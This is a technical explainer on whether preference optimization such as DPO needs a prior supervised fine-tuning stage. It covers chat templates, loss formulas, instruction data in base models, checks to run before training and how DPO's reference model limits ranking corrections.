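# Does Preference Optimization Need Supervised Fine-Tuning First?

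## The two training stages and what it means to need the first

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge corpus of raw text. The resulting base model has had no dedicated training to follow instructions or chat. Developers then usually train it in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from judgements of which answers are better or worse.

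Most published recipes use a two-stage pipeline. They run supervised fine-tuning first, then start preference optimization from the resulting model. *Value Drifts* (2025), which traces how a model's values shift during training, calls this order common practice and gives training stability and overall performance as the reasons. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 follow this order and then add a third stage, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

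Several research groups have dropped SFT, combined it with preference optimization into a single stage, or used only a small fraction of the usual SFT data. Their results seem to conflict, partly because the groups did not all test the same thing.

### One prompt in four forms

Every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has had chat training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for users of its Transformers library, treats this as the key to understanding chat models. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, given the same words, answers in two sentences and stops. Both models produced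 the fact, but the base model did not put it in the form of a reply or stop after giving it.

A chat template supplies that shape with fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's and show where each turn ends. The table shows a short question from Hugging Face's guide in the forms relevant here (the rejected answer is invented).

| Form | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Plain text for a base model | Which is bigger, the moon or the sun? |
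| The same prompt in a chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that ends the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Demonstration | The templated prompt, then "The sun." and an end marker |
| Preference pair | The templated prompt with two responses: "The sun." (chosen) and "The moon." (rejected) |

A base model given a question without a chat template may answer it or produce more quiz questions, since web pages contain plenty of those. The template removes this ambiguity, but only for a model that has learned its markers. The markers are arbitrary, and Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B use different ones despite coming from the same base model. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes such models drastically worse.

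A demonstration is one prompt with one response to imitate. Lambert includes a small classroom exercise that shows how quickly demonstrations teach the format. It trains OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter base model, on a public set of them. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers, but after a few hundred updates it gives concise answers and stops. The exercise has no control group, so it doesn't show whether preference data would have taught the same thing.

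A preference pair holds a chosen response and a rejected one to the same prompt. The appeal of such data is partly cost, since people can often pick the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that a team of about 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later pipelines. They wrote demonstrations for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt for another set of 33,000. Today a stronger model often does both jobs, which makes demonstrations cheap and weakens the argument from cost, but doesn't settle whether preference optimization needs SFT first.

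### The three formulas

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that response. The SFT loss on one demonstration is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this loss over all demonstrations. If the model gives "The sun." a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. The pretraining loss has the same form, but in SFT developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to answer questions and not to predict what users will type. The end marker counts as part of the response, which is how the model learns to stop.

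Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preferences in two moves. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that scores a response with a single number. They usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring $y_w$ (the chosen response, $w$ for "wins") to $y_l$ (the rejected one, $l$ for "loses") is $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$. Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The language model then generates its own responses, and training adjusts it towards

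$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses that the model samples. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from that of the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference model stays frozen throughout. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. A larger value keeps the model closer to the reference but limits how much it can increase the reward.

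Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective, whose best solution has a closed form, and turned it into a loss on preference pairs. For one pair it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w)-\Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

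Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. The quantity $\Delta_\theta(y)$ compares the probability the current model gives a response with the probability the reference model gives it. The loss on a pair falls when $\Delta_\theta$ rises for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. At the start the model equals the reference, so $\Delta_\theta$ is zero for both responses and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, a common setting, doubling the probability of the chosen response and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.626.

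The DPO loss drops by the same amount whether the chosen response's probability rises from 20% to 40% or from one in a billion to two in a billion. The SFT loss is much higher in the second case. Much of the dispute over skipping SFT comes from this difference.

### Why the SFT model is both start and reference

Preference training needs a starting model, whose parameters it updates, and a reference model, against which the loss measures change. These roles are separate, but the standard pipeline uses copies of the SFT model for both. InstructGPT already did this, starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model and applying a penalty at each token for drifting from it.

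The reasons for doing SFT before RLHF are fairly concrete. Raters judged responses that came mostly from the SFT model, so the reward model is reliable on similar text and unreliable elsewhere. A penalty for moving away from the SFT model keeps the language model's responses close to the text on which the reward model is reliable. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The starting point also matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces occasionally. If the model almost never produces the wanted kind of response, there is nothing to reward and training stalls, which is known as the cold-start problem.

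DPO inherited the arrangement along with its objective. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the responses in the preference data are samples from the SFT model, and that model is therefore the natural reference. They also say what to do when no SFT model exists: make one from the preference data, by training on the chosen responses alone,

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

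This is ordinary SFT with the chosen responses as demonstrations. It is meant to narrow the gap between the model that produced the data, which is unavailable, and the reference model that the loss uses instead. They did this with 170,000 Anthropic dialogues whose responses came from an unknown model. They fine-tuned the base model Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses, then ran DPO on the result. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) still uses this recipe in an ablation, alongside DPO with the untouched starting checkpoint as the reference.

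The original DPO paper did not recommend running DPO on a raw base model, but it did not show that doing so fails either. Its dialogue experiment compares DPO with SFT on the chosen responses, prompting the base model, and picking the best of many samples. No run skips the supervised step. The paper's advice is based on an argument about where the data came from.

That argument applies less well to current practice. Even in the DPO paper's summarization experiment, the preference data came from a different, similarly trained SFT model. In Olmo 3's DPO stage, one block of 125,000 pairs has chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, neither of which is the model being trained. Developers still put SFT first in such cases, but the reason can hardly be that the SFT model wrote the data. The remaining reasons are practical, and experiments can test each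 one: the model should already follow the template, stop at the right point, and give the chosen responses a reasonable probability.

### Three things "need" can mean

"Does preference optimization need SFT?" runs together at least three questions.

Needing SFT first can mean needing a separate SFT stage, with its own run and checkpoint, before preference training begins. One-stage methods skip that stage and train a base model on preference data in a single run. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines them as methods that add two losses, the SFT loss on the chosen response and a weighted preference term. ORPO is the best-known example. When ORPO works from a base model, it shows that a separate SFT stage is unnecessary, but not that the model can do without imitating chosen responses, because the SFT loss is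 still one of the two terms.

Another question is whether the training objective needs a supervised term, a plain $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on good answers, at any stage. Only runs without this term can settle the question, such as those that apply DPO or KTO directly to a base model. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, and Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *KTO* that it can do without SFT when the base model is good enough.

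The last question is whether anyone must collect demonstrations beyond the chosen responses already in the preference pairs. This may matter most to a team on a budget, and the answer can be no even where a separate SFT stage is essential. For example, the fallback in the DPO paper includes a full SFT stage but trains it only on the chosen responses.

| Pipeline | Separate SFT stage | Supervised term anywhere | Demonstrations beyond the chosen responses |
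|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DPO paper, dialogue experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| ORPO from a base model | No | Yes | No |
| DPO or KTO from a base model | No | No | No |

An experiment that moves from the top row to the bottom one changes three things at once. In a much-cited test of this sort, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) compared DPO on a base model with DPO after SFT on a separate set of dialogues. The relevant appendix is headed "SFT is a required step before DPO". The comparison shows that something in the supervised step mattered, but not whether it was the separate run, the loss, or the additional dialogues. Gorbatovski and colleagues isolated the schedule better in one of their experiments by drawing the SFT data and the preference pairs from the same dataset, so that the extra stage would add no knowledge.

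A chosen response can still be a poor demonstration, because it was only preferred to one other response, which may have been worse. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that further SFT on the chosen responses alone made the model worse on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same data improved it. That model had already been through SFT, though, so imitating mediocre responses could hurt it more than it would hurt a base model.

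Claims that SFT is needed also differ in strength. Tunstall and colleagues write that without SFT models "are not able to learn at all" from feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that DPO always needs SFT "for best results", and Lambert writes in his course slides that SFT is still needed as a foundation for maximum performance. Someone who has preference data and little else could still be right to choose a pipeline that falls well short of the maximum.

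### Datasets and tests that recur

Most of the experiments on this question draw on the same few resources.

- UltraChat is a set of 1.47 million multi-turn dialogues that GPT-3.5-Turbo generated; the usual SFT version is a filtered subset of about 200,000.
- UltraFeedback has 64,000 prompts with four model responses each, which GPT-4 rated; in the version that Tunstall and colleagues made, the top-rated response is the chosen one and a random pick from the other three is the rejected one.
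- MT-Bench poses a question and a follow-up in each of eight areas of knowledge, several times over, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn prompts and reports how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline's.
- The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval corrects that win rate for the judge's bias towards longer answers, which matters here because a model that has not learned to stop writes very long ones.
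- GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems with a definite final answer.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas.

Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4, when used as a judge, is known to favour wordy answers and models trained on its own output. UltraChat was generated by a related OpenAI model, and UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4 itself. Some of the improvement in MT-Bench or AlpacaEval scores from SFT on UltraChat may therefore reflect similarity to GPT-4's output rather than better answers. This concern doesn't apply to GSM8K and IFEval, which are scored without a GPT-4 judge.

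## Checking how close the base model already is to the wanted behaviour

Even when an experiment skips SFT and runs DPO directly on a base model, the model may already have learned from demonstrations. Many developers now include instructions with answers in pretraining or in mid-training, a shorter late phase that uses the same next-token loss on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of text. Two groups can therefore both skip SFT while one starts from a model trained on a million chats and the other from a model whose training data included such text only by accident.

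### Instruction data inside base models

Meta trained the first Llama models, released in early 2023, on web pages, code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and Stack Exchange threads. The threads contain many questions with answers, but Meta did not include them to teach the model to be an assistant. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, the base model behind Zephyr, seem similar. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) describes both as not tuned on instruction or preference data. But Mistral AI has not published its pretraining corpus, so outsiders can't check what it contains.

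Alibaba's developers mixed instruction data for many tasks into the pretraining of Qwen2 to improve instruction following, as they had for earlier Qwen models, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024). *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes using a finished chat model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, to extract question-answer pairs from existing texts and write new ones. The mathematical corpus grew from 700 billion tokens to over a trillion for Qwen2.5-Math, and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) says the general Qwen2.5 models were also trained on the Qwen2.5-Math data. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports a corpus of 36 trillion tokens, of which trillions were written by models, including question-answer pairs and instructions.

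*Olmo 3* reports that its mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens includes 1.1% from the SFT set of Tülu 3, 5% from Flan (an older collection of academic tasks rephrased as instructions) and about 8% reasoning traces. The Tülu 3 share amounts to 1.45 million documents, about seven times the number of dialogues in the filtered UltraChat set. The team also had a reason unrelated to chat for including this material. In a test on an earlier mix of the same total size, adding the instruction data and reasoning traces raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. The same Flan subset was already in the late-stage mix that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) introduced, so the small OLMo 2 model in Lambert's classroom exercise rambled even though it had probably been trained on instructions too.

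*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models include instruction data in mid-training. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes mid-training on multi-turn transcripts of coding agents, and *EngGPT2* (2026) was mid-trained on public post-training datasets formatted in its own chat template. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) likewise formats reasoning examples with Qwen3's chat template, in runs roughly ten times the size of a typical SFT run. Mid-training on such data differs little from SFT except in name and scale. Microsoft AI (2026), by contrast, used no text generated by language models in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove such text from the sources it collected.

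### How far tuning moved the older base models

Even base models without deliberate instruction data can be close to a chat model in their next-token predictions. Lin and colleagues gave questions to a tuned model, such as Llama-2-7B-chat, and recorded its answers, taking the most probable token at every step. They then gave the base model each question and the answer so far, one position at a time, and checked where it ranked the tuned model's next token. Across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%.

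A token produced by the tuned model counted as shifted if the base model ranked it below third. Across three pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each, only 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted. In two of those pairs, the tuned model had been through SFT alone. Most of the shifted tokens were related to style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", while the words that carried the facts were mostly unshifted. The two models disagreed most in the first few tokens and less as the answer went on.

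This comparison favours the base model, which always continues from text that the tuned model wrote. At 77.7% agreement, a 200-token answer still has about 45 positions where the base model would have ranked a different token first, and one early departure can turn an answer into a list of further questions. The ranking also doesn't show how probable each token was, and a first-ranked token may have a probability of 0.3 or 0.95. The result is good evidence that the base model already has much of the knowledge, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model would give the answer by itself.

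Lin and colleagues also tried to get answers from base models without training them further. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prefix before every question, made up of a set of rules and three fixed question-answer examples written in a polished assistant style. GPT models graded the answers from 1 to 5. With the prefix, base Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, ahead of the official SFT version at 4.44. Base Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare template and 4.33 with the prefix, slightly below the chat version's 4.47.

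URIAL did less well in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran it on MT-Bench. Mistral 7B again came close to its tuned version (6.67 against 6.85), but Llama 3 8B scored 5.75 against 7.86 for Meta's tuned model. Part of that wider gap is probably due to better tuning rather than a worse base model. Llama 3 8B fell furthest behind on the follow-up questions, scoring 4.65 against 7.42. All three URIAL examples are single exchanges, and when Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

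They also found that the decoding settings accounted for much of the base model's performance. When they always took the most probable token and penalized repetition, a later version of base Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions with no examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens, while the tuned version scored about the same throughout. A base model can therefore look ready at temperature zero but much less ready at the higher temperatures that reinforcement learning uses to explore.

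### One model under several templates

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models answer questions or merely continue them. They first gave several models 500 mathematics questions with no template and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output attempted an answer, regardless of quality. They then repeated the test with the template DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, which describes a conversation in plain text, and with Qwen's own chat template.

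The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the R1 template. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate without a template, which led Liu and colleagues to call it a nearly pure base model. The Qwen2.5 models did the reverse and answered 100% of the time when they saw the bare question. Accuracy followed the same pattern on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average score | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average score |
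|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen team pretrained its models on questions and answers joined into a single text, which would make the base models "SFT-like". The team has confirmed in its reports that the pretraining data included question-answer pairs, but the joined format remains a hypothesis. Results from DPO or reinforcement learning without SFT on Qwen2.5 therefore transfer poorly to Llama 1 or Mistral 7B.

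A model can also learn to answer questions without learning the chat template. The Olmo team tested this when it prepared the Tülu 3 chats for mid-training. With plain line breaks between turns, the resulting model scored 49.43 on GSM8K. With the special tokens of a chat template it scored 0, and with the same template written as ordinary text it scored 46.02. The zero came mainly from answer parsing, because the model kept outputting the special tokens. The team chose the line breaks, so Olmo 3's base model was trained on over a million chats but never on the markers later used to separate turns. When the team trained this base model with reinforcement learning, simple prompts worked far better than the standard template.

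The evidence on markers is inconsistent across Qwen models. Qwen2.5-Math worked with Qwen's chat format, though with some loss in performance. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports in an appendix that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce gibberish, so the experiment had to use plain text instead. For Qwen3.5-9B-Base, Qwen states that it trained the markers so that users can fine-tune with the official template without also retraining the model's embeddings (the vectors that represent each token). This matters for LoRA, which trains small added matrices and usually leaves the embeddings frozen. Because Qwen models differ in this way, a team should test the exact checkpoint it has.

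### Checks to run before training

A team can do all of the following in an afternoon, before it commits to a pipeline.

1. Read the technical report and model card for the words "instruction", "question-answer" and "post-training data". "Synthetic" alone means little. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over eight trillion synthetic tokens, but about 6.5 trillion of them are rephrased web text.
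2. Take about 500 held-out prompts from the preference data, some of them with two turns, and put them in the intended template. Sample answers at the temperature that training or deployment will use.
3. Count separately how often the model answers, how often it keeps the required format, and how often it emits the end marker before the length limit. A judge model can do the first count and a short program the other two. It is worth reading fifty outputs as well, because a benchmark score of zero may only mean that the parser failed.
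4. Repeat the test with a plain-text prompt, and again with three examples in front of it.
5. Compute the log-probability of the chosen responses under the intended template.

With 500 independent outputs, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is precise enough to separate the cases in the table below. The last column is a judgement from the evidence so far rather than a tested rule.

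| What the samples look like | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense under the template, answers to plain prompts | The model has not learned the markers | A plain-text template, or SFT that also trains the embeddings |
| Good answers that run on past their end | The model has not learned the end marker | A short SFT run |
| Repeats or further questions, but answers once examples are present | The model can answer but does not do so by default | SFT before preference training |
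| Answers, format and endings mostly right | Pretraining probably included similar data | Preference training without SFT, compared with a short-SFT control |

The log-probability of a response is its SFT loss with the sign reversed. For a response of $T$ tokens it equals $T\log\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A 200-token answer has a log-probability of about −241 if $\bar p$ is 0.3 and about −102 if it is 0.6, so doubling $\bar p$ makes the whole answer $2^{200}$ (about $10^{60}$) times more probable. Even at −102 the model would almost never produce that exact answer by chance, so the total is hard to interpret by itself. It also depends on length. A 50-token answer with $\bar p = 0.3$ has a log-probability of about −60, which is higher than that of the 200-token answer at 0.6, even though its tokens are less probable on average. The per-token log-probability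 is a better basis for comparison, but only between models with the same tokenizer, since different tokenizers cut the text into different pieces.

An average can hide a very low probability on an important token. Suppose 199 tokens of the answer have probability 0.6 and the end marker has a probability of one in a million. The average falls only from 0.60 to 0.56, but the model will almost never stop where it should. The end marker therefore needs its own figure, and so do the first ten or so tokens, where Lin and colleagues found the largest shifts. The official chat model of the same family is a useful comparison. Scoring the rejected responses in the same run takes little extra compute and shows how often the model already ranks the pairs correctly, which is relevant to what DPO can change.

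### What the numbers can predict

The sampling rates are most useful for assessing the cold-start problem. If a single sample succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of eight succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^8$. This probability is 57% when $p$ is 10% but under 8% when $p$ is 1%. Liu and colleagues ran this check with eight samples per question, and every base model they tested produced enough correct answers to learn from.

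DPO learns from fixed pairs, so its loss can still fall when the model's answering rate is low. A very low log-probability for the chosen responses is a more relevant warning sign, but the DPO loss doesn't measure it. There is no agreed threshold for how low is too low.

None of these measurements predicts how good the final model will be. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started with average scores between 7.9 and 33.1 under the three templates Liu and colleagues compared, but reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions raised all three to about 40. A model that readily answers questions may also answer ones it should refuse. In Lin and colleagues' test, Llama 2 7B with a bare template scored 3.05 for helpfulness but 1.57 for safety. Qwen2.5 attempted every mathematics question, but results on mathematics may not hold for open-ended chat.

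A log-probability can also be high because the answer was in the model's training data. The Olmo team found complete test or validation sets of some benchmarks in its candidate mid-training data, much of it from Flan, and public preference datasets can leak into a corpus too. A team that finds surprisingly high log-probabilities should score some newly written prompts and answers before concluding that the model needs no SFT.

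## How the reference model limits what DPO can change

DPO without SFT normally uses the base model as both the starting point and the reference. The loss then measures change from a model that may give good answers a very low probability. Such a model may improve little, and the experiments suggest this is because training stops long before it reaches the best solution of the DPO objective. The mathematics mostly rules out the other explanation, that the best solution lies close to the reference.

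### How much change the objective allows

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this closed-form solution of the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all responses add up to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, but dividing the formula for the chosen response by the formula for the rejected one cancels it, leaving the reference ratio times $\exp\big((r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))/\beta\big)$.

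Under the usual assumption about raters, the reward difference is $\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ if a share $\alpha$ of them prefers the chosen response. Substituting it gives the result that Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, use as their starting point:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

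Suppose three raters in four prefer the chosen response, giving odds of 3 to 1. The last factor is then $3^{10}=59{,}049$ with $\beta=0.1$, or about 11 nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm), and about 110 nats with $\beta=0.01$. If the reference favours the rejected response by 5 nats, a factor of 148, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ favours the chosen one by 6. The objective permits large relative changes, but if the reference favoured the rejected response by 20 nats, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ would still favour it.

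Chen and colleagues also calculated what share of pairs a perfectly trained model would rank correctly, meaning that it gives the chosen response the higher probability. They used a validation set in which several people had voted on each pair. For Zephyr's DPO model, the ideal share was between 90% and 100%, depending on $\beta$, but the real model ranked only 42% of pairs correctly. The ideal figures are somewhat generous because the calculation treats a unanimous vote of four raters as 99.9% agreement. Even so, the optimum doesn't explain why the real model reached only 42%.

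Most preference datasets hold a single label per pair, so each pair taken alone has $\alpha=1$. Its loss keeps falling as the ratio grows without bound, so even the optimum doesn't limit the ratio. How far the model moves depends on how large the loss gradient remains and on when the developers stop training.

### What it takes to reverse a ranking

Let $c$ be the number of nats by which the reference favours the rejected response, and let $m$ be the number of nats by which the current model favours the chosen one. The DPO loss on the pair is then

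$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m+c)\big).$$

At the start $m=-c$, which gives the usual initial loss of 0.693. When $m$ reaches zero, the two responses are equally probable and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss falls steadily as $m$ grows, so the ranking is right if and only if the loss is at or below this value (Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues).

The gradient shows how hard it is to get there. For one pair it is

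$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta_\theta(y_l)-\Delta_\theta(y_w)]\big).$$

The weight $w$ starts at one half and always equals $1-e^{-\mathcal{L}}$, so it shrinks as the loss falls. The table gives the weight and the loss at the point where the ranking flips, for $\beta=0.1$.

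| Reference favours the rejected response by | As a factor | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats (tie) | 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 5 nats | 148 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| 20 nats | about 490 million | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 50 nats | about $5\times10^{21}$ | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

For the last pair, the weight just before the ranking flips is about one seventy-fifth of its initial value. Rafailov and colleagues correctly describe the weight as higher when the model's implicit reward puts the pair in the wrong order, but that reward measures the change since the reference and doesn't depend on $c$. A pair that the model already ranks correctly and a pair that it has backwards by 50 nats both start with a weight of one half, and both lose weight at the same rate for each nat they move. Training can therefore lower the average loss a good deal by widening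 the gaps in pairs that were already ranked correctly. *FocalPO* (2025) works with this tendency by concentrating training on those pairs.

A gap of 50 nats is less unusual than the factor in the table suggests. If both responses are 200 tokens long, it amounts to a quarter of a nat per token, so the rejected response's tokens are on average 28% more probable. A difference in length alone can also produce such a gap. If tokens have a typical probability of 0.6, each additional token lowers a response's log-probability by about half a nat, so a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a log-probability about 51 nats lower.

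### What happened to rankings in training

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, with three random seeds each. Every model went through SFT before DPO. They tracked how each model ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings when the validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because the margins widened on pairs the model had ranked correctly from the start. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. The other two models behaved similarly.

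The pairs that were hardest to change had reference gaps of more than 400 nats. In one, a user says they will look up a VPN service on a review site. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing VPNs, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The loss on this pair rose from 0.693 at the start of training to 3.05 at the end, so training had moved the pair in the wrong direction.

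There seems to be little reason to correct that ranking, though. "You're welcome" is one of a few natural short replies, while the long paragraph is one of a vast number of possible long ones. A model could give good VPN advice every time without ever making that exact paragraph more probable than "You're welcome". Chen and colleagues say they don't advocate ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They also report a version that averages over tokens, which removes the direct effect of length. On that version, the chat models they tested also ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most datasets.

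Their appendix covers Mistral 7B and both Zephyr models that Hugging Face trained from it, which allows a comparison directly relevant to skipping SFT.

| Share of pairs ranked correctly | Mistral 7B, base | Zephyr after SFT | Zephyr after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca Farm, whole responses | 40.6% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Alpaca Farm, per-token average | 53.2% | 54.5% | 54.3% |
| Anthropic pairs (test), whole responses | 45.8% | 46.2% | 46.5% |
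| Anthropic pairs (test), per-token average | 52.9% | 49.5% | 50.9% |

Sampling up to 1,000 pairs would produce differences about this large by chance, so SFT had essentially no effect on the rankings. Chen and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned several models on the chosen responses themselves, and they point out that such training contains no information about which of two responses is better. So although DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking, that is not a reason to do SFT first. If SFT helps DPO, it must do so by raising the probability of both good and mediocre answers.

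Chen and colleagues then varied the strength of the reference term to test whether it was responsible. They multiplied $c$ in the loss by a coefficient $\gamma$, so that $\gamma=1$ is ordinary DPO and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference, and trained Pythia 2.8B with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2. GPT-4 judged 500 responses from each model. With a weak reference term, the parameters moved further from their starting values and ranking accuracy rose, but beyond a certain distance the win rate fell. With $\gamma$ at 1.25 or more, win rate and ranking accuracy rose and fell together. The two also diverged within a single ordinary DPO run, while the test loss was still improving.

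The reference term therefore blocks corrections, but it also protects the model's ability to write. It is uncertain how far this applies to a base model. Pythia had already been through SFT, so staying close to its starting point preserved a working chat model. A base model that can't yet hold a conversation would lose less by moving away from its starting point, and it needs to change more.

### Both responses can stay improbable

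Even a corrected ranking may change nothing that a user would notice, because the DPO loss fixes only a ratio. If DPO delivers the full 11 nats from the example above and all of it goes to a 200-token chosen response, that response becomes 59,049 times more probable. But if its tokens have a typical probability of 0.3, spreading the gain evenly raises that probability only to 0.317. Reaching 0.6 would take 139 nats. With the same loss, the 11 nats could instead go entirely to an end marker, raising its probability from one in a million to about 6% and visibly changing the model's behaviour.

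*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a more drastic example. It has three possible responses, where A is better than B and both are far better than C. The reference produces only A and B, and the preference data come from the reference. Suppose it gives them 60% and 40%, and training produces a model that gives A 9%, B 1% and C 90% (the percentages are invented). The ratio of A to B has risen from 1.5 to 9, and at $\beta=0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.608, yet the model now produces the worst response 90% of the time. The RLHF objective rules this out because its penalty becomes infinite when a model produces something that the reference never does. The DPO loss is equivalent to that objective only at the optimum, and during training it depends only on the probabilities of A and B.

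Real DPO runs show a milder form of this. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on pairs of summaries and found that the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, with the rejected ones falling further. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms with contour maps that the loss decreases along such a path.

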